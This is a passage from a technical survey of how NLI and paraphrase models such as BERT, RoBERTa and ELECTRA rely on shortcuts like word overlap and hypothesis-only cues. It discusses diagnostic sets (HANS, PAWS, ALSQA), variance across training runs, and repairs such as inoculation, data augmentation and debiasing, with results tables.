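Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models do better because pretraining has made them better at learning from rare examples, such as the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule. As indirect evidence, they collected 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles, used GPT-2 models to sort them by probability, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words better. RoBERTa-large's perplexity was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on the most probable fifth of the sentences and 33% lower on the least probable fifth. For BERT, the differences were 4% and 15%. The experiment shows that larger models predict unusual sentences better, but it does not test whether this is why they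 do better on HANS.

Size does not help much if the model sees almost no training examples. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned much larger models on only 128 MNLI examples. OPT with 30 billion parameters scored 89.0% on two-label MNLI but 59.3% on HANS. OLMo2 with 32 billion scored 87.4% and 61.5%. RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million parameters, got 96% of the HANS overlap items right after six epochs on all of MNLI. A random sample of 128 MNLI pairs would usually contain no exceptions to the overlap rule, so the low scores fit the idea that models need to learn from the exceptions. The comparison with RoBERTa-large is loose because the models, the training method and the portion of HANS all differ.

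### Paraphrases and reading comprehension

The second task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data was Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) counted about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and only 20% of these are not paraphrases. A model that always answered "paraphrase" for such pairs would be wrong on about 200 of them, or 0.05% of the data.

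Zhang and colleagues built PAWS to contain many more of these exceptions. For the Quora part, a program swapped words or phrases within real questions, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?". A language model filtered out unnatural results, and annotators corrected or rejected the rest. Five people then judged each pair, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. PAWS sentences are therefore closer to ordinary text than the templated ones in HANS.

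For reading comprehension, Bandel and colleagues used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, including some questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. The shortcut is to treat a question as answerable if its words appear in the paragraph. To test for this, they made ALSQA, a set of 365 questions. They chose SQuAD questions that shared few content words with the paragraph and had trained annotators rewrite them using the paragraph's words, without changing what the questions meant or whether they could be answered. One unanswerable question is "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?", about a paragraph that mentions Chrysler, vehicle categories and 1977.

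The table shows the results for both tasks as percentages. ELECTRA is another pretrained model. The ALSQA rows are for models that only had to decide whether a question was answerable.

| Diagnostic set | Model | Epochs | Benchmark | Consistent | Inconsistent | Reliance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | RoBERTa-base | 1 | 89.4 | 93.7 | 9.3 | 84.4 |
| PAWS | RoBERTa-base | 6 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 21.9 | 68.2 |
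| PAWS | RoBERTa-large | 1 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 19.0 | 76.0 |
| PAWS | RoBERTa-large | 6 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 23.9 | 70.9 |
| PAWS | ELECTRA-base | 1 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 17.5 | 71.8 |
| PAWS | ELECTRA-base | 6 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 35.1 | 54.4 |
| PAWS | ELECTRA-large | 1 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 23.9 | 74.5 |
| PAWS | ELECTRA-large | 6 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 42.0 | 51.7 |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA-base | 1 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 53.7 | 37.1 |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA-base | 6 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
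| ALSQA | ELECTRA-large | 1 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 18.1 |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA-large | 6 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 72.3 | 18.8 |

PAWS stayed hard for all of these models. The best, ELECTRA-large after six epochs, had a total accuracy of 56.6%. About 28% of the pairs in this test set are paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored about 72%. Longer training helped every model somewhat, but size had no consistent effect. RoBERTa-large had a slightly larger gap than RoBERTa-base after six epochs, and ELECTRA-large had a slightly larger gap than ELECTRA-base after one epoch.

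On ALSQA, the larger model had half the gap, but it also scored 7 points higher on SQuAD, so the improvement also showed up on the benchmark. Longer training made almost no difference. Bandel and colleagues note that ELECTRA-large's gap had been about 4 points wider in the middle of the first epoch, so its reliance on the shortcut may have already fallen somewhat before the first measurement. With fewer than 200 questions in each group, differences of about a point are not meaningful.

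### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained network and lasted three epochs. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

Accuracy on the MNLI development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the inconsistent overlap items in HANS it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The amount of variation depended on the construction:

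| Inconsistent overlap items | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Two nouns joined by *and* | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The original HANS paper tested a single BERT model, which scored 0% on both swapped subjects and passives. The score on passives was typical of BERT, but the score on swapped subjects was partly due to an unlucky run.

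*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports on five copies of BERT-large that were pretrained with different seeds and then each fine-tuned on MNLI 20 times. HANS scores varied both between copies and between fine-tuning runs of the same copy, while accuracy on MNLI's matched test set stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%.

McCoy, Min and Linzen think that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Stronger built-in biases in the model, or training data that covers more constructions, would reduce the number of these solutions.

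### Correlated items in templated sets

HANS has 30,000 items, so one might expect its scores to be very stable. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, worked out why they aren't. They trained each of several models ten times and tested it on standard and diagnostic sets. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 otherwise. For a set of N items, the variance of accuracy between runs is

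Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term comes from items flipping between right and wrong independently, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from items flipping together. If a run that gets one passive sentence right gets all of them right, adding a thousand more does not make the score more stable.

For BERT-base, the standard deviation of HANS accuracy across random seeds was 1.51 points. It would have been 0.10 if results on different items had varied independently, so the 30,000 items in HANS give a score about as stable as 130 unrelated items would. On MNLI the standard deviation was 0.24 points, compared with 0.18 if items had varied independently. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS items and found blocks of correlated items that matched the templates.

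(The 1.51 points are for HANS as a whole. The inconsistent overlap items, which vary most, are only a sixth of the set, and runs that do better on non-entailed items tend to do worse on entailed ones.)

Zhou and colleagues also compared natural and synthetic items within one diagnostic set, EQUATE, which tests reasoning about quantities. After adjustment for the number of items, BERT-base's scores on the part from real-world sources varied about as much as its MNLI scores, while its scores on the synthetic part varied 13 times as much. The two parts contain different kinds of problems, so the synthetic part's templates may not explain all of the difference.

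Choosing when to stop training did not remove the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to select the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each run, and tested it on the other 20%. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation across runs hardly changed.

Accuracy on natural benchmarks can also vary substantially across seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on RTE, another entailment dataset, had a variance of 18 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4 points.

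### Groups of runs with a shared strategy

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that runs with high and low HANS scores also differ systematically in another way, which would not be expected if the variation on HANS were only noise. They took the same 100 BERT models, mixed the weights of two at a time, and measured the error of each mixture on MNLI. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, the mixture is αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α going from 0 to 1.

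Mixtures of two models worked well on MNLI when both models had high HANS overlap scores or both had low ones. When one scored high and the other low, their mixtures had higher error than either model alone. Juneja and colleagues then used the size of this increase to sort all 100 models into two groups, without using their HANS scores. The smaller group, with 12 models, scored an average of 9.6% on the inconsistent overlap items, and the larger group averaged 30.1%.

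Models in the larger group tended to do worse than those in the smaller group on the inconsistent constituent items, where the hypothesis is a complete clause from the premise. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group had learned some grammar and used it for a different shortcut, while the smaller group treated sentences more like unordered sets of words.

The groups also differed slightly on MNLI, at 84.4% and 83.9%, a gap of about 49 of the 9,815 development pairs. This gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within a group, so MNLI accuracy did reflect some difference between them. If full-overlap exceptions are as common in the development set as in the training data, only six or seven of the 9,815 pairs are exceptions, so the groups must also differ on other kinds of examples. However, Juneja and colleagues used the same MNLI examples to form the groups and to compare their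 accuracy.

Models trained on QQP also fell into two groups. But accuracy on QQP matched the grouping better than accuracy on PAWS did, so word order may not be the best description of what separated them. During training, some models near the boundary switched groups, while those near the centre of a group became more settled in it. Training for more epochs may therefore not fix every run. RoBERTa models trained on MNLI did not form clear groups, and they did better on the HANS overlap items.

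### A blind benchmark or a noisy test?

MNLI may have too few exceptions to the overlap rule to show a real difference between models. Getting 55% of these exceptions right instead of 5% would raise a run's MNLI accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points. The runs also differ more on MNLI than their overall accuracies suggest. On average, two of the 100 BERT models gave different labels to about 7% of the development pairs, or nearly 700 pairs, but these disagreements had almost no net effect on overall accuracy.

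The 100 models in the *Underspecification* experiments were so close on MNLI that their order was largely luck, and no other test could have predicted it. Even the two halves of MNLI's own evaluation data, one from the same genres as the training set and one from different genres, had a rank correlation of only 0.11. The rank correlation of 0.07 between MNLI and HANS accuracy is therefore weak evidence that HANS scores are too noisy to predict much about natural text. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found similarly small differences between models in 1,000 runs of BERT-base on a small paraphrase dataset. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the models' true error rates was only 0.21.

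Another diagnostic test of word overlap adds meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to MNLI examples. Across the same 100 models, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports a correlation of only about 0.2 between scores on this test and scores on HANS. A model's HANS score was therefore a poor predictor of how it handled overlap in edited natural examples. Boglioni and colleagues looked for such correlations within single training runs, after removing the part of each diagnostic score that accuracy on the training task could predict. The correlation between the same two test sets could be positive in one model and negative in another.

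"Noisy" is also ambiguous here. A finished model will give the same answers each time it is tested on HANS, and it would score nearly the same on new sentences from the same templates, so the low score is a real property of that model. It is uncertain whether another training run would produce a similar score, or whether the model would also score low on sentences unlike the templates.

Someone could settle the second point by scoring the 100 runs on natural exceptions to the overlap rule, perhaps hand-checked ones from SNLI, and seeing whether the runs with low HANS scores do worse. The published comparisons of these runs use overall MNLI accuracy, which doesn't measure performance on those exceptions separately. Some of the 526 MNLI pairs that all 100 models got wrong look like overlap errors. In one, the premise says a man leaves his horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and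 the hypothesis swaps the two horses. But because every run failed on these pairs, they can't be used to tell the runs apart.

### What a single HANS score can support

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. A HANS score from a single run can show that this particular model fails on passives, or that a model can score 84% on MNLI while failing on them. It can show how BERT usually behaves only for constructions on which runs hardly vary.

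A single run's score is also weak evidence that one model type or training method is better than another. With a standard deviation of 12 points, two ordinary BERT-base runs will often differ by 15 or 20 points on the inconsistent overlap items. To stand out clearly from chance variation, a difference would have to be around 35 points between two single runs, or about 11 points with ten runs of each. The largest effects in Bandel and colleagues' NLI results are well above what is needed with six runs per model, but the small reversals on PAWS may be due to chance.

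Sellam and colleagues released 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT and a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, to make claims about procedures easier to test. The method repeatedly draws random samples of both the seeds and the test items, with replacement, and recalculates the average score each time. The spread of those averages shows how uncertain the result is. Resampling individual HANS items would still understate the uncertainty about other constructions, because all the HANS sentences are generated from only 30 templates.

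## Training on diagnostic examples: whether repairs carry over

If a model fails a diagnostic set because of a rule it also uses on natural data, training it out of that rule should change its answers on natural data too. If the failure comes from some oddity of the diagnostic sentences, training should fix it without changing the model's other behaviour. Researchers have tried several kinds of repair, mostly on NLI models, and have usually reported accuracy on the diagnostic set and the original benchmark before and after.

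### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails a diagnostic set. They take a model already trained on the original dataset and continue training it on at most 1,000 diagnostic examples. They stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five epochs. Then they test the model again on the original test set and on unseen diagnostic examples.

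They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both test sets. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model could easily learn from them.
- Neither score changes much. The diagnostic set has probably exposed a weakness of the model itself.
- Accuracy on the original test set falls, whatever happens on the diagnostic set. The two datasets probably conflict, for instance because one has an annotation artifact that the other lacks.

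Liu and colleagues tried training on diagnostic examples with ESIM and DA, two of the models in the original HANS experiments. They used five "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues had built, mostly by altering MNLI pairs. They also tested two reading comprehension models on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage.

| Test set | What is unusual about the examples | Gap after training | Original benchmark |
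|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Almost closed | Unchanged |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Almost closed | Unchanged |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Mostly remained | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Mostly remained | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs about quantities | Closed | Fell substantially |
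| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60% closed | Fell (by 7% for one model) |

ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation tests. A model can pass both tests by learning to ignore a phrase that hardly anyone would write, without changing how it treats overlap or negation elsewhere. The original failures on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles natural pairs.

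The failure on misspellings is more likely to matter outside the test, because people do misspell words and the extra training did not help much. A version of ESIM that also processed individual letters did no better. (The length mismatch test is less worrying. ESIM's accuracy on it was only 2.5 points below its MNLI accuracy to begin with.)

ESIM also needed just 100 examples to close the gap on numerical reasoning, which is too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that three rules correctly label about 82% of the numerical reasoning set. The answer is contradiction if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", neutral if the hypothesis contains one of them, and entailment if only the premise does. If ESIM picked up rules like these, the training gave it new shortcuts that could have caused some of its new errors on MNLI. Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw,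 since a model can learn to ignore the last sentence of every passage.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar result for inference from tables. After training on 100 to 300 altered examples, RoBERTa-large did better on altered examples but worse on the original test sets.

### Adding examples about word order to MNLI

For HANS, researchers have mixed new examples into the MNLI training data instead of training on them afterwards. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from the same 30 templates as HANS, without repeating any HANS item, and retrained their four models on MNLI plus these pairs. The models then did very well on HANS, except that DA, which cannot represent word order, still failed on items that depend on it.

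The effect on MNLI differed between models. BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points, which is within ordinary variation between runs, while SPINN lost 3.1 and DA lost 6.4. DA had no way to learn the grammar behind the new labels, so it may have given word overlap less weight everywhere, including on natural pairs where overlap was useful evidence. If so, its HANS failure reflected a reliance on word overlap that also shaped its MNLI predictions.

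Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples. They asked whether BERT lacks the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires, or has it but does not apply it to inference. If BERT has the knowledge, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others.

Their most effective method was to use an MNLI hypothesis as a new premise and swap its subject and object to make a new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT-base 15 times with each set. The table gives mean accuracies in percent, with the 100 ordinary BERT runs from the previous section as the baseline.

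| Test items | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Consistent overlap items | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Inconsistent overlap items | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| – Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| – Prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| – Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| – Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Inconsistent subsequence items | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
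| Inconsistent constituent items | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |

Adding 1,215 training pairs reduced the reliance gap on the overlap items from 68 points to 4 and raised average accuracy on the consistent and inconsistent items from 62% to 75%. Accuracy on items with relative clauses rose by 50 points, although none of the pairs were added specifically to cover relative clauses. Apparently, BERT already had usable information about word order, but training on MNLI did little to make the model use it. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help.

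The result was different for passives, where accuracy on inconsistent examples rose from 1% to 13% but accuracy on consistent ones fell from 100% to 67%. The two final scores average 40%, which is worse than guessing. BERT had become less likely to answer "entailment" without learning what a passive means.

MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout, but BERT's predictions on natural pairs may still have changed. Suppose its accuracy on natural pairs with full overlap changed as much as its accuracy on the HANS overlap items, falling 19 points where the rule is right and rising 45 where it is wrong. Such pairs are so rare in MNLI that the fall would lower overall accuracy by about 0.10 points and the rise would increase it by about 0.03. Min and colleagues report MNLI accuracy to the nearest whole point, so the change would not be visible. They did not separately score the natural pairs where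 the rule is wrong, which would have been a much better test of whether the repair carried over.

### Learning the phenomenon or the template

A model that improves on HANS after training on HANS-like pairs may have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by withholding six of the 30 templates from training at a time. BERT did well on some of the withheld templates, such as those for sentences that begin with *certainly* or *probably*. But it scored 0% on entailed passives when it had seen only non-entailed passives in training, perhaps because it had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

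BERT was also tested on an outside set of comparisons between animals and people, with different vocabulary from HANS and often implausible sentences ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"). Training on HANS-like pairs helped BERT a lot on the short sentences but only modestly on the long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so part of what BERT learned may have depended on length.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, examined the problem more systematically with two types of inference, the dative alternation ("I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him") and reasoning about *more than* and *less than*. They turned 58 MNLI premises into templates, had crowdworkers suggest new phrases for each slot, and generated hypotheses automatically. Their premises are therefore closer to natural text than those in HANS.

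Before any extra training, BERT got 99.9% of the entailed dative pairs right but only 2.3% of the contradictions. The contradictions came from deleting the thing given, so that a promise to lend Italy some land became a promise to lend Italy. All the words in these hypotheses also occur in their premises, and BERT almost always answered "entailment". So the errors expected from HANS also occurred on sentences modelled on those in MNLI, though the hypotheses were still artificial.

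BERT reached about 90% accuracy on the contradictions with 4,000 training examples, while its MNLI accuracy fell by about 2%. It needed at least 10,000 examples to do well on numerical reasoning, and its MNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5%. Under Liu and colleagues' method, these results would suggest that the main problem in both cases was a gap in MNLI, since BERT learned the new material once it had examples.

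Rozen and colleagues then made the training and test examples differ in one respect at a time. BERT learned the dative alternation well enough to apply it to verbs it had not seen in the new examples, but training on simple sentences worked less well for complex ones. For numerical reasoning, they trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges with the same sentence templates. Accuracy on the other ranges stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples, though it was much higher on numbers from 30 to 49. BERT had probably memorised which pairs of numbers go with which labels.

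This makes a successful inoculation weaker evidence of a gap in the training data. The model may have learned only the distribution of the diagnostic set, in which case its new score predicts its performance on natural sentences about quantities no better than its old score did. To find out, researchers need to test the model on new examples that differ from the training examples in ways that should not matter.

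### Counterfactually edited training data

Another approach is counterfactual augmentation, in which crowdworkers edit natural sentence pairs just enough to change their labels. The original and edited versions then differ mainly in what determines the label, which should make incidental patterns less useful to a model.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this with an existing set of 1,700 SNLI pairs and edited versions of them, 8,300 pairs in total. They trained RoBERTa-base on this set, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 unedited pairs alone, then tested all the models on MNLI. They did 20 runs per training set and used five different samples of ordinary pairs.

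Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 original pairs, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Results were also similar on most diagnostic tests. On the negation stress test, the models trained on edited pairs did worse than both other groups, possibly because the edits strengthened the association between negation words and contradiction. None of the models scored above 3% on HANS, a figure that presumably covers only the inconsistent items.

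Reduced variety is a likely reason for the disappointing results. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size, because an edited pair repeats most of the original. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, collecting edits for training has no clear benefit.

These edits did not target a particular shortcut, whereas Min and colleagues' swaps all trained BERT to be sensitive to word order, so the negative result is compatible with their improvement on HANS. But it counts against the broader hope that training on examples built to isolate the cause of a label will help a model more on natural data than training on ordinary examples.

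Model-written edits have also had mixed effects. In *Macro* (2026), a study of multilingual text classification, edited examples from one method improved accuracy on both datasets tested, while those from another lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

### Debiasing methods and their benchmark cost

Debiasing methods change how the model learns from the training examples, but not the examples themselves. Many begin with a weak "biased model" that uses only the suspected cue. For HANS, this might be a small classifier whose inputs are the share of hypothesis words found in the premise and a measure of word similarity.

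In the product-of-experts method, training combines the main model's probabilities p with the biased model's probabilities b:

p′ = softmax(log p + log b)

If the biased model gives the right label a high probability, the main model learns little from that example. It learns mostly from examples where the cue does not predict the right label, and at test time it runs without the biased model.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation as an alternative. They first train an ordinary "teacher" model and then train a second model to reproduce its probabilities, after making them less confident on examples that the biased model can solve. If the teacher gives label j the probability p_j, and the biased model gives the correct label the probability β, the new target is

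target_j = p_j^(1 − β) / Σₖ p_k^(1 − β)

For example, if the teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and β is 0.8, the targets become about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The second model still learns which label is right, but with less confidence.

Over five runs of BERT-base, product of experts raised mean HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.2%, and confidence regularisation raised it to 69.1%. Product of experts lowered the MNLI test score by 1.6 points, whereas confidence regularisation did not lower it.

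*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives results for more methods, with the figures for earlier ones taken from the papers that reported them. Its own method, SoftLE, moves some probability to a dummy label when an ordinary model is very confident about a training example.

| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.4 |
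| Product of experts | 84.2 | 64.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 | 69.1 |
| Example reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 |
| Debiasing masks | 81.8 | 68.7 |
| SoftLE | 81.2 | 68.1 |

All five methods did better on HANS and slightly or moderately worse on MNLI. More recent debiasing work has also raised HANS accuracy, by up to 12.6 points in *UNMASK*, which covers BERT and RoBERTa.

A loss of accuracy on MNLI could mean that the model had been using the shortcut to get natural examples right. Utama and colleagues found two signs of this for product of experts. Most of the lost accuracy was on examples that the biased model could solve. Adding the biased model back at test time restored the original MNLI accuracy but also the poor performance on HANS, so the same overlap information helped on natural data and hurt on the diagnostic set.

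However, product of experts also gives the main model less to learn from, so it may have done worse on those MNLI examples only because it had hardly trained on them. The results for confidence regularisation support this explanation, since that method still has the model learn from all the examples, and it improved accuracy on HANS just as much without lowering accuracy on MNLI. BERT may well have used overlap on many MNLI pairs, but it could evidently learn to get about as many right while relying on overlap less.

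The loss of accuracy was larger for paraphrases. On QQP, overlap features alone were enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples, and the biased model gave the right answer a probability above 80% on 53% of them, compared with 12% for MNLI. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on the paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%. On ordinary QQP paraphrases, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 80.8%, and even confidence regularisation lowered it by 3.4 points. So a repair aimed at a diagnostic set can clearly change behaviour on natural data when the shortcut works on enough of that data.

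*UNMASK* also tests more directly whether classifiers rely on these cues in natural examples. A language model edited MNLI pairs to remove a suspected cue while keeping the relationship between the sentences the same, and a second language model checked the result. If the classifier then gave a lower probability to the label associated with the cue, the researchers concluded that it had been using the cue. By this measure, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and the confirmed cues included word overlap. Reducing overlap usually changes the correct label, a problem these edits avoid. But the edits often removed several cues at once, which makes it harder to tell how much each one contributed. The size of such an effect on natural pairs also need not match the error rate on HANS.

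### Training on model-written examples

Developers increasingly train language models on text written by similar models. This could strengthen a model's existing reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut appears more often in the generated text than in the original data. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with MNLI and HANS. They expected training on generated examples to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS.

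The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to write MNLI-style sentence pairs and used it to generate about 1.8 million of them. To represent six stages of training, they trained other copies as classifiers on between 0 and 391,722 real MNLI examples. They then trained each classifier further on about 18,000, 36,000 or 73,000 examples, either real or generated.

The expected pattern was clear only for the classifier that started with 20,000 real examples. HANS accuracy also dropped noticeably for the classifier trained on all of MNLI, but it did not fall steadily as the amount of generated data grew. On MNLI, enough generated data helped the less trained classifiers about as much as real data did. On HANS, real data usually helped more or did less harm, a difference that MNLI accuracy alone would not have shown.

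The composition of the generated data may explain why the effect was not larger. Full overlap was more common in the generated data than in the real data, both among entailments (3.9% compared with 1.6%) and under the other two labels. By Zhang and Pavlick's counts, the overlap rule was right in about 92% of the generated cases where it applied and 90% of the real ones. Exceptions to the rule made up 0.12% of the generated data and 0.06% of the real data. Models seem to learn from such exceptions, so the extra ones may have offset some of the harm, although nobody checked the labels that the generator gave them.

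As a control, Zhang and Pavlick selected generated examples so that every entailment had full overlap and no other example did. Classifiers trained on these examples approached zero accuracy on the inconsistent overlap items and did worst on almost every test, including those on natural data. Their poor results on MNLI are expected, because about 98% of real MNLI entailments lack full overlap and the classifiers had learned from the selected data to reject such pairs. HANS has no low-overlap items, so testing on it could show the stronger reliance on overlap but not the new errors on natural entailments.

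## Hypothesis-only cues: what a dataset allows and what models do

A model has to compare two sentences to detect word overlap. Other cues are in the hypothesis alone, so a model that uses them could label a pair correctly without the premise.

### What partial-input baselines revealed

Researchers look for hypothesis-only cues by training a partial-input baseline from scratch on the hypotheses alone. If predicting NLI labels required comparing the premise with the hypothesis, this baseline would do no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores about 34% on SNLI.

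Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on single words and word pairs from the hypotheses. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, 53.9% of the MNLI test examples from the same genres as the training data, and 52.3% of those from other genres. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported similar results for a neural network, which scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

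To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each label occurs with each word:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In their counts, all 52 hypotheses containing *Nobody* were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing *sleeping*, while 93% of the 44 containing *tall* were neutral. SNLI's premises mostly describe people doing things, so a worker could contradict almost any of them by writing that the person was asleep. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that *cat* is typical of contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs. No single word appears in much of the data, but sentence length also helps a classifier. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer.

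Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two for which workers had written the hypotheses. But a high score does not always mean that annotators left clues. On a dataset about the roles of people and things in events, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models given the whole input. Many hypotheses in that dataset resemble "Experts were sentient", which a reader can judge from general knowledge. On another dataset, the model seemed to have learned that ungrammatical hypotheses were usually not entailed.

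Replacing the crowdworkers with language models makes the cues stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. BERT classifiers that got only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, nearly always as a contradiction. A classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, so the two sets share many cues. (Current language models can also exploit cues of this kind when they answer, according to *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*)

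### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier labeled correctly, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. They then tested three models that were among the best at the time, giving them both the premise and the hypothesis. Two of these models, DA and ESIM, are also in the original HANS experiments. The MNLI columns cover the same genres as the training data, and accuracies are in percent.

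| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI easy | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The split into easy and hard examples resembles a diagnostic set made from natural examples, since the cues give the right label on the easy examples and often a wrong one on the hard ones. Hard examples still contain cues. If most contradictions containing *no* are easy, then *no* will appear in the hard set mainly in examples labeled entailment or neutral.

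However, a model that used exactly the same cues as the classifier would get 0% of the hard examples right, and these models got 56% to 73%. Some of the gap between easy and hard accuracy may come from difficulty. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI, which scored 98.9% on a sample of 276 easy SNLI hypotheses and 83.1% on a sample of 285 hard ones. GPT-4o, which they did not fine-tune, also dropped, from 96.3% to 85.6%. That drop could mean that the hard pairs are less clear-cut, though OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on SNLI.

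### From the dataset to the model

Many readers inferred from these baselines that if a cue is enough for a model that sees only the hypothesis, a model that sees both sentences also uses it. This is plausible because the cues are simple and using them reduces training errors, but a hypothesis-only model has no alternative to them. Srikanth and Rudinger compare it to a person who has to learn a task from examples with the relevant context removed. That person must rely on giveaways, while someone who gets the whole examples may learn to do the task properly.

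Three groups have tested full models directly by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise. They changed it in different ways and reached different conclusions.

### Editing the premise to change the label

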